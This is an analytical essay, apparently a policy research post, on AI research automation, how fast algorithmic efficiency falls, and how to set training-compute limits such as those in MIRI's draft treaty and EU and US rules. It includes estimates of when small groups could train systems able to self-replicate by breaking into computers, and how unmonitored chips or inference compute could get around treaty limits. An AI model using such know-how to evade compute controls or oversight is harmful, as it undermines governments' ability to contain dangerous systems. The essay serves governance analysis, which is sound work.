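AI already does much of the coding, but the remaining work can limit how fast progress goes. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their usual speed, the whole job would be only five times faster. This is Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into it, with human code review becoming the constraint as Claude generates more code.

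OpenAI's data show a similar pattern. In mid-August, its research organisation got 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. But people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

Judgement may be improving too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at making research decisions, and the Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. In company tests, models also beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but did badly at complex debugging.

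Optimisation problems suit AI unusually well because a computer can check each attempt. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that attempts are easier to check in some parts of building a model than in others. Agents can cheaply try thousands of changes to the prompts and software around a finished model. Changes to the main training run are harder because it is expensive to find out whether an idea will work at full scale, so choosing which ideas to try may need deep human thought. On this view, more AI labour produces better algorithms, but the easy improvements may run out quickly.

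### Whether the returns hold up

Growth economists have a standard way of estimating r from history, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, the rate of improvement is

rate of improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is efficiency and L is research labour. The exponent λ gives the benefit of adding researchers, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. When progress is steady, r also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so

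r ≈ ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

This puts r on the borderline. But the table above assumed that a doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce. In their fuller model, better algorithms first have to make AI systems more capable, and those systems then have to add to research effort:

feedback strength = r × research effort gained per unit of ability × ability gained per unit of efficiency

Progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips if r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 (an increase of 1 in its natural logarithm) adds 6.5 points. For r to equal 1, each extra point must therefore increase research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

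The observed gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up programming at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% a point, and

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

A doubling of efficiency would increase research effort by a little under 50%, but the next doubling would take 100% more effort. The feedback is therefore too weak to sustain an acceleration.

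Different inputs can change this answer in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's own work, not research as a whole. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the other two thirds didn't speed up, fourfold labour would increase research effort by a factor of only about 1.6 (the cube root of 4), or 3% a point, and the feedback strength would drop to 0.19.

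However, the same paper cites an Epoch AI estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting the whole process of building a model. With effort still tripling, r would be 2.1 and the gain required would fall to about 7% per point, so a true gain of 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI use went from light to heavy, so the latest models may add much more per point than earlier ones did. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

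A study from the research group Forethought, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examined how past progress in software affects the rate of further progress, and estimated that better algorithms alone don't produce an acceleration. Steady progress in agriculture and semiconductors has likewise required more and more research effort. If AI research does accelerate, it will be because AI systems can do the research.

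Even a feedback strength above 1 might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that run one after the other and take 50 days each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that process a hundred times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 50.5, and speeding it up further can't bring the total below 50. Training would become about twice as fast, then stop improving until AI learned to speed up the other process. Progress could also be confined to narrow skills such as coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A system might then get very good at making AI training efficient without getting much better at the abilities that would make it dangerous.

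### How large the experiments have to be

For a small group, the most important premise is the one about experiments. Barnett is concerned that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress "through inference alone", meaning by running finished models without training large new ones. That would work only if the research needs few experiments or small ones. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation could carry out the following:

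| Compute per experiment | Time on 16 H100s | Experiments per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 4 hours | 2,000 |
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 20 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 0.2 |

If each experiment takes 10²⁰ FLOP, the chips could run 2,000 a year. A few people couldn't design and interpret that many, so an automated researcher would help greatly. At 10²² FLOP, a handful of people could keep the chips busy. An automated researcher might still choose better experiments, but it couldn't run more of them. At 10²⁴ FLOP, one experiment would take five years, even with a thousand brilliant automated researchers.

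Economists ask whether labour and computing are substitutes or complements here. If they are substitutes, more thinking can replace experiments; if they are strong complements, extra thinking achieves almost nothing without more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out from changes in relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether research on larger models needs larger experiments.

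Suppose, as a middle case, that AI labour has a one-third weight in research effort and experiments on a fixed number of chips have the rest. Doubling the labour then increases effort by only 26% (the cube root of 2). With r at 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.6 times as long as the one before, and progress would accelerate only if r were above 3. Better algorithms might make up some of the difference by reducing the compute that experiments need, but only for experiments that require a model of a certain ability rather than a certain size.

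Large companies can get around a shortage of chips by selling better AI and buying more hardware with the revenue, which small groups mostly cannot do. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, describe a wider process in which AI also speeds up other technology and the production of goods. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of such feedback loops add up, so an acceleration can sustain itself even if no single loop reaches a strength of 1. The same automated researcher could therefore set off a self-sustaining acceleration at a company with a million chips but fail to do so for a small group.

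There is some evidence that scale matters for the improvements themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. They illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model, where A is again efficiency and T is training compute:

ability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

An actor with T = 10 that improves A from 1 to 10 raises its ability from 10 to 100, and better algorithms can't raise it any further. An actor with T = 1,000 can keep improving until its ability reaches a million. If the real relationship is anything like this, a small group with an automated researcher would soon have algorithms it lacked the compute to use.

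If small experiments suffice and their results work at small scale, the floor could fall very fast. A group with 16 chips and a stolen or downloaded researcher system would then close a thousandfold gap in a little over three years if r were 2, as the earlier table shows. The group might not even have to do the research, because large companies could discover the improvements with their own automated researchers, and a small group would gain from any that leaked or were published.

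## How far apart the cost floors are, and what that means in years

With known methods, only the simpler kinds of replication have a minimum training compute that outsiders can estimate in FLOP. The table gives the best evidence for each threshold. Three thresholds are split across rows because their grades differ too much to share one. An empty cell means there is no public estimate.

| Threshold | Best evidence | Kind of floor | Training compute | Running hardware | What the number leaves out |
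|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication by breaking in | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 4 of 31 runs | Upper bound, 2026 methods | 3 × 10²³ to 8 × 10²³ FLOP | One A100 | Failed experiments, well-defended targets |
| Self-sustaining replication | Tests of the separate skills | | | | |
| Help for novices with known weapons | Anthropic's CB-1 placement of Claude Haiku 5.5 | Upper bound if the placement is right, October 2026 methods | | A few dollars of chip time per user | Laboratory and materials |
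| Help for experts with new weapons | No Anthropic model placed at CB-2 | | | | |
| Broad superhuman ability, known methods | No agreed working system | | | | |
| Broad superhuman ability, brain-like algorithm | The human brain | Rough upper bound on the floor in principle | 6 × 10²² FLOP | One gaming PC to about 1,000 GPUs | Finding the algorithm |
| AI research automation | Company figures on partial automation | | | | |

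The lower end of the range in the first row is the earlier estimate. The upper end comes from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post for MIRI. He estimates the training compute of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older Alibaba model that also uses about 3 billion parameters per token, at roughly 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

The figure of 6 × 10²² FLOP for broad superhuman ability assumes an algorithm nobody has found, so it isn't comparable with the replication figures. Two models from 2024 allow a comparison using methods from the same year. Qwen2.5-14B, which could copy itself to an open machine, took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ and was nowhere near broadly superhuman. If nobody could have done much better with that much compute at the time, the floors for replication and broad superhuman ability were at least 1.4 orders of magnitude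 apart, a factor of about 24. This comparison doesn't give an upper limit on the gap.

### If any one ability counts, or if all four do

Suppose a system is dangerous as soon as it has any one of the four abilities. The cheapest ability then sets the cost:

floor for any = the lowest of the four floors

We can bound the lowest floor despite the empty cells, because an upper bound on any one floor is also an upper bound on the lowest. If replication by breaking into computers is enough to make a system dangerous, the training floor is at most about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, whatever the other three floors are.

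Now suppose a system must have all four. It can't cost less than the most expensive ability alone, and it might cost more. But a developer could train four separate models and bundle them, so if a bundle counts as one system,

highest of the four floors ≤ floor for all ≤ sum of the four floors

The sum is at most four times the highest floor, so the two limits are never more than 0.6 of an order of magnitude apart. This doesn't help much in practice, because a single missing estimate leaves the highest floor without an upper bound, and several are missing.

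### Whether one model crosses several thresholds together

If general ability drives all four, a developer who aims at one threshold may cross others without trying. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how far a single number can describe a model. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 40 it explained 81%.

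This is a good fit for such a simple formula. If it held exactly, each threshold would have its own difficulty on the scale, and every developer's models would cross the thresholds in the same order, crossing two at once only if their difficulties were close. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so leading developers would take about a year to get from one threshold to another 0.55 units higher.

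The exceptions matter for some thresholds, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on a software-engineering benchmark, while several Claude models did worse on one that uses images. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found that a second number, which its author named "Claudiness", captures this mix of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. Replication and AI research both depend heavily on coding, so a developer who specialises in coding could probably reach those thresholds earlier than a general score would suggest. None of the 38 benchmarks measures whether a novice succeeds in a laboratory. Crossing one threshold is therefore some evidence that a model is near the others, but it doesn't show how near.

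### How fast the floors fall

Estimates of how fast the floor with known methods falls differ by more than a factor of ten, in large part because people measured different things.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from text, not the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or agent. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, now calls this assumption clearly false and accepts a critic's point that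 progress could have been much slower or faster than the paper estimated.

Ho, Denain and colleagues used their ability scale instead of text prediction. First they looked at models that Meta had trained by the same recipe at different sizes, to see how much ability extra compute buys. On average, each unit of the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168 to C. Then they looked at how much the leading models had gained each year that extra compute didn't explain, which was 0.297. To get that gain from compute alone, a developer would have needed

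e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times as much

The central estimate is therefore a sixfold fall a year. But the first step rests on only twelve models in three families, and the result depends heavily on which family is used. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Scher measured more directly how quickly the cheapest model with a given score gets cheaper once some model has reached that score. He used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at the time an average of ten benchmarks, and drew a line at each score level through the models that successively set a new lowest price. The median line showed prices falling 16-fold a year, and his weighted average was about 60-fold. His best guess, taking other work into account, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

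This "catch-up" rate seems the right kind of measure for estimating when a small group could repeat what a large company has done. It includes later training stages and the savings from distillation, which Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude and which a follower would certainly use. But the method is fragile. At one capability level, the line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. A week later, Anthropic released a similarly capable model that had apparently used far less. The calculation counts the difference as one week's progress, which gives a rate of about 30,000-fold a year for that level. Another level gives only twofold. After a critic objected, Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The median was still 16-fold a year, though the average fell to 44-fold.

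Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also by Ho, reviews these studies and estimates about tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho says this is a guess that could easily change.

The cost of running models also falls. Scher cites another study that found the price of a given benchmark result dropped 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold.

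### Why these rates may not apply to dangerous abilities

Measuring progress this way requires choosing a level of performance first, and the choice can greatly change the result. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed for a program to label 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, or fell about threefold a year. At 88%, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a factor of about 250,000 a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why. Early methods can reach an easy level with more compute, but they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, so nearly all the progress at the hard level is attributed to new algorithms. The four thresholds differ greatly in difficulty, and those that no system has crossed have no series of record-holders to measure.

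Newer models may also be better at benchmarks than at anything else. Developers tune models to well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data. Both make progress look faster than it is. A related problem is that reasoning models get some of their improvement from using more compute to answer. Scher thinks this matters little, because even the full cost of a harmful task is usually small. He points to a study in which an AI system produced working software attacks for about $24 each. His argument seems right for a single attack, but less so for automated AI research.

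Some forecasters have explicitly allowed for the difference. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* takes a rate of progress from image recognition and applies a "domain transfer multiplier". Users can adjust the multiplier if they expect progress towards transformative AI to be faster or slower, but nobody has measured what it should be.

### Whether small developers gain as much

A rate measured on large models might be wrong for small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing improvements from a small modern language model, one at a time and together. Including estimates from other papers, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year at most. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain.

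Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance target. Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they got a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes that help more at larger scales, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

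Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, got a similar result for small runs with a different method. They combined published training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Recipe and data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. They warn that their models were too small to benefit from some improvements, and that their tests were fairly easy multiple-choice questions.

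An estimate of 1.5-fold a year may be too low for a group with 16 H100s. Ninety days on those chips gives about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 12,000 times the largest run by Patel and Han and nine times the budget at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain. That much compute is small today but would have been large in 2023. Scher compares two Alibaba models that are closer to the relevant size. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40-fold a year. This is only one pair of models, and Scher chose it partly because both were unusually efficient.

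Future improvements might still work only at 10²⁵ FLOP or more, in which case small groups would stop benefiting. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they kept making their runs larger. If compute stopped growing, they suggest, developers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The experiments can't settle this, because Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate by several orders of magnitude, and even a correct account of progress since the LSTM wouldn't show how much progress remains from today's models.

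### From orders of magnitude to years

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that everyone gets more performance for the same money. Large developers will therefore usually reach a dangerous ability first, and smaller ones later. The yearly efficiency factor determines how much later.

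Let C be the training compute that a threshold requires with today's methods, and g the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After t years it is C ÷ gᵗ. A group that can afford B FLOP reaches the threshold when C ÷ gᵗ = B, so

t = log₁₀(C ÷ B) ÷ log₁₀(g)

If someone chooses a threshold that needs 10ᵏ times as much compute, C rises by that factor and the date moves by

shift = k ÷ log₁₀(g) years

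At threefold progress per year, each order of magnitude between cost floors corresponds to 2.1 years for any group with a constant budget, whether that budget is small or large.

Suppose a group trains on 16 H100s for 90 days, and a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods. At the treaty draft's optimistic settings, the group can use 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is too little by a factor of about 800, or 2.9 orders of magnitude. If the system would take 10²⁷ FLOP, the gap is 3.9 orders of magnitude. Neither requirement is an estimate for any of the four thresholds.

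| Yearly efficiency factor | Years per order of magnitude | Years until the group can match 10²⁶ FLOP | Years until it can match 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 (very small runs) | 5.1 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| 3 (text prediction to 2023) | 2.1 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| 6 (ability scale) | 1.3 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 10 (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 20 (Scher's best guess) | 0.77 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 60 (Scher's weighted average) | 0.56 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

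If the group started in October 2026, it would match the 10²⁶ run in late 2032 with threefold progress per year, in autumn 2029 with tenfold and in mid-2028 with sixtyfold. Uncertainty about the rate can matter more than the choice between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. Raising the requirement to 10²⁷ adds one year at tenfold progress, while slowing progress from tenfold to threefold adds 3.2 years at 10²⁶.

For the 2024 comparison, the formula gives a delay between plain copying and broad superhuman ability of 2.9 years if progress is threefold a year, or about nine months if it is sixtyfold. Both delays are minimums because the gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude is itself a minimum.

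Chip settings matter less. With 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, the group gets about 5 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days, which delays every date by ten months if progress is threefold a year and by five months if it is tenfold. For a budget fixed in dollars, cheaper hardware brings the dates forward. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of computing per dollar about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. This raises threefold yearly progress to 4.2-fold and cuts the time per order of magnitude from 2.1 years to 1.6.

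Running the chips for longer saves little or no time, because a run that starts earlier has to use older methods. A two-year run does eight times as much computing as a 90-day run. If methods improve threefold a year, that lets the group start 1.9 years earlier, but the run takes 1.75 years longer, so it finishes only about eight weeks sooner. If they improve tenfold a year, the group finishes ten months later than it would with the 90-day run.

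Scher's post includes a forecast that tests the faster rates at about this scale. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would reach 65 with around 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s could supply in about 140 days at the same optimistic settings. His 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The critic of his method gave a similar central figure, 3 × 10²³ FLOP, though he thought the index would overstate real progress.

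### Waiting for an open-weight release

A group doesn't have to train anything if a developer publishes the parameters of a capable enough model. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index. The difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the lag at three months and 7 points.

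The lag is longer on some skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month gap into seven or eight months. But people often test open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting may have made the models look worse than they are.

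Even an eight-month wait is short compared with the time training would take. To match a 10²⁶ FLOP run in seven months, the group with 16 H100s would need algorithms to improve about 100,000-fold a year. If it waits for an open-weight release, it only needs enough hardware to run the model, and the largest open-weight models fit on 13 H100s.

The choice of threshold also moves the date less on this route. The date now depends on when the leading developers cross the threshold, and their budgets grow as their algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues cite a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year in the training compute of notable models. If that continues at the frontier, and the lag for open models stays the same, the shift becomes

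shift = k ÷ log₁₀(4.1 × g) years

If progress is threefold per year, a tenfold difference then corresponds to about 11 months instead of 2.1 years. If progress is tenfold per year, it corresponds to about seven months instead of a year.

All of this depends on a few companies continuing to publish their best models. The measured lags come from models those companies released, but a company that believed its model had crossed one of the four thresholds might withhold the parameters. A small group would then have to steal them or train its own model.

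## Setting a compute limit when the dangerous level is unknown

There is no public estimate of how much compute it would take, with known methods, to train an AI capable of serious help with weapons, broad superhuman ability or automated AI research. A government that wants to cap training still has to put a number in the law before anyone trains a dangerous model. The number depends on the government's best guess at the dangerous level, how unsure it is of that guess, and how much risk it will accept.

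Suppose a regulator's best guess is that training a dangerous system would take at least 10²⁷ FLOP. The regulator could describe its uncertainty about that minimum as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then set the limit where the chance that a dangerous system could be trained below it is low enough. The best guess and both levels of uncertainty in the table are invented.

| Accepted chance that a dangerous system fits under the limit | Limit if one standard deviation is a factor of 10 | Limit if it is a factor of 100 |
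|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 10% | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1% | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²² FLOP |

A regulator that accepts a 1% chance that the limit is too high would set it about 200 times lower in the second case, even though its best guess of the dangerous level is the same in both. Someone can therefore expect danger only at around 10²⁷ FLOP and still want a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

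### MIRI's numbers and its two bets

The MIRI Technical Governance Team reasons in a similar way, but without explicit probabilities. Its draft treaty has these limits:

| Training compute | Rule | Cost at $1 million to $2.5 million per 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Under $10,000 to $25,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run and can pause it | Up to $1 million to $2.5 million |
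| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than that |
| Further training of a finished model (post-training) above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than $100,000 to $250,000 |

Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body change these numbers. It could also make exceptions, even above the ban threshold, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts as a full operation, so a developer can't get under a limit by using lower precision.

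The drafters want to prevent superintelligence, which they define as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". They also want to stop before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. They don't claim that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is dangerous, and they think even the leading models of 2025, which were trained with far more compute, were not yet dangerous in this sense.

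They chose a limit below those models partly because nobody can tell how close the models are to being dangerous. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological weapons, and automated AI research seemed plausible within a couple of years. The team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

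The team also expected the treaty to take one to two years to come into force, by which time better methods would get more out of 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows how much compute the same result would have taken at the start of the delay.

| Yearly efficiency factor | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 60 | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

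DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which the team considers close to the frontier, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Even at threefold progress, a two-year delay would let developers overtake both models without breaking the limit. At sixtyfold progress, a legal run would probably use more effective compute than any training run in 2025, and the limit would hardly be cautious.

Higher limits had practical advantages. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips, though the team gave this little weight. It did set the monitoring threshold high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

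The team admits that its numbers depend on two gambles. The first is that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty starts. The second is that no secret new algorithm will be good enough to produce one in a run below 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would check that every run above 10²² FLOP uses only approved methods, so a developer with a secret algorithm would have to stay below that limit.

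The second gamble is riskier than it appears from the 10²² FLOP figure, because a developer who doesn't declare a run can exceed it. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored, could pass 10²² FLOP in about a week on the draft's optimistic settings and reach 10²³ in about ten weeks. The team accepts that unmonitored chips would remain a problem, and says only that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 16 chips, which would take two years, "might be detected".

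### How a wider definition of danger lowers the limit

Barnett calls an AI system "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any one of four conditions:

1. It can directly cause catastrophic harm.
2. It can substantially help to develop a system that could.
3. Someone could modify it to cause such harm directly.
4. Someone could modify it to help develop such a system.

Because one condition is enough, the limit has to be below the cheapest of the four. Let H be the training compute for a system that meets the first condition and R the compute for one that meets the second. Let m be the factor by which later modification can make up for a smaller training run. If the modification itself takes negligible compute, then

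limit < (the lower of H and R) ÷ m

Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow about a factor of ten for future improvements made after the main training run. The next table uses that factor for m, with invented values of 10²⁷ for H and 10²⁶ for R.

| What the limit has to prevent | Limit must be below |
|---|---|
| Systems that can cause the harm directly | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Also systems that can help to build them | 10²⁶ FLOP |
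| Also systems that someone could modify into either kind | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The same, after two years of threefold progress | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The last figure is close to MIRI's limit, but other starting values would have given a very different figure, and MIRI didn't derive its limit this way. With these starting values, widening the definition lowers the limit by a factor of 100 before any allowance for delay.

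Whether a model meets the second condition depends heavily on what "substantially" means. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its research was significantly faster with AI. If that counts as substantial help, and the research leads to a harmful system, some models already in use meet the condition. Barnett says that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous, so he must mean more help than this. Elsewhere he describes the condition as automating AI research "sufficiently" to lead to a directly dangerous model. That is probably a higher bar, but he also says that nobody knows how to measure whether a system has reached it.

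### What the limits would leave out

MIRI's treaty would do little to stop models from copying themselves. The small models that have already done so took somewhere between 3 × 10²³ and 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so some are under the treaty's compute limit. People could keep using all of them because it permits existing models. This fits the drafters' aim of preventing superintelligence, but the treaty comes too late for anyone who thinks replication alone makes a system dangerous.

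The separate limit on post-training covers any further training of models that are older than the treaty. It allows 10²³ FLOP, which is 200 times the compute used in one of the steps that turned Llama 3.1 405B into Tülu 405B. The treaty therefore also depends on no existing model being within 10²³ FLOP of becoming dangerous. This becomes less likely the longer governments take to agree, because the treaty exempts whatever models exist on the day it starts. A treaty that began in late 2026 would exempt GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI places at its Critical level for hacking.

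Byrnes's brain-based estimate of training compute, 6 × 10²² FLOP, is also well below the ban threshold. A declared run of that size would need approval, and inspectors would have to refuse it because its algorithm wouldn't be on the approved list. But 16 unmonitored H100s could finish the run in about six weeks on the draft's optimistic settings, or in a little under four months with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. If Byrnes is right, the compute limits would offer little protection once somebody found the algorithm.

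### Why the treaty restricts research

A fixed compute limit holds back AI only while methods stay roughly the same. If methods become three times as efficient each year, one H100 could match what 16 can do today in two and a half years. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it would take about 14 months. Governments would then have to monitor single chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, while allowing work on narrow applications.

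Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in algorithmic progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. A method outside deep learning might reduce it far more, and they concede that the treaty would not be robust to one. In their abstract, they call the plan technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence "if implemented today". They wrote that in November 2025 and kept it in the version published in July 2026, after eight more months of algorithmic progress.

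Governments would look for forbidden research by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence services. The drafters think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a forbidden project might be very small. Byrnes's upper guess for a new approach is 30 person-years, which is equivalent to ten people working for three years.

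A limit on training compute also doesn't cover the compute used to run a model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training limit could match models above it if users gave it enough compute to answer with. However, a model at the level of GPT-4, given 100,000 times its usual running compute, might be unable to use most of it. The treaty's definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, so inspectors who check training runs would miss this kind of improvement.

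### The EU's 10²⁵ and the American 10²⁶

Existing rules set higher compute thresholds than MIRI proposes and require much less of developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may still release the model, and can try to show that it doesn't pose systemic risk despite its training compute.

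President Biden's executive order, in force until January 2025, set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers who exceeded it had to explain how they protected their models' parameters and share the results of safety tests. According to a reader's comment on MIRI's post, California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP to define a "frontier model" and includes fine-tuning in the total.

No one has shown that AI becomes dangerous at either number. Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter. It identifies, with little effort, the few models that deserve attention, and tests of those models then determine what their developers must do. In 2024, a threshold of 10²⁶ was above nearly every model, and one of 10²⁵ covered the leading ones. Heim and Koessler considered a threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ very cautious, even for a filter.

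They also argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with a higher threshold, because compute is a crude measure of risk. MIRI instead combines the strictest requirement, a ban, with the lowest threshold. The disagreement is mostly about whether people can recover from a mistake. If a filter misses a risky model, a regulator can adjust it the following year, but MIRI doubts that anyone would get a second chance with superintelligence.

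A ban and a filter also have to move in opposite directions over time. Suppose both start at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. To stay at the same level of ability while methods improve threefold a year, the ban has to fall to 3.7 × 10²³ by 2026. To catch only the leading models, whose training compute grows about fourfold a year, the filter has to rise to 6.4 × 10²⁶ by then, about 1,700 times the limit for the ban.

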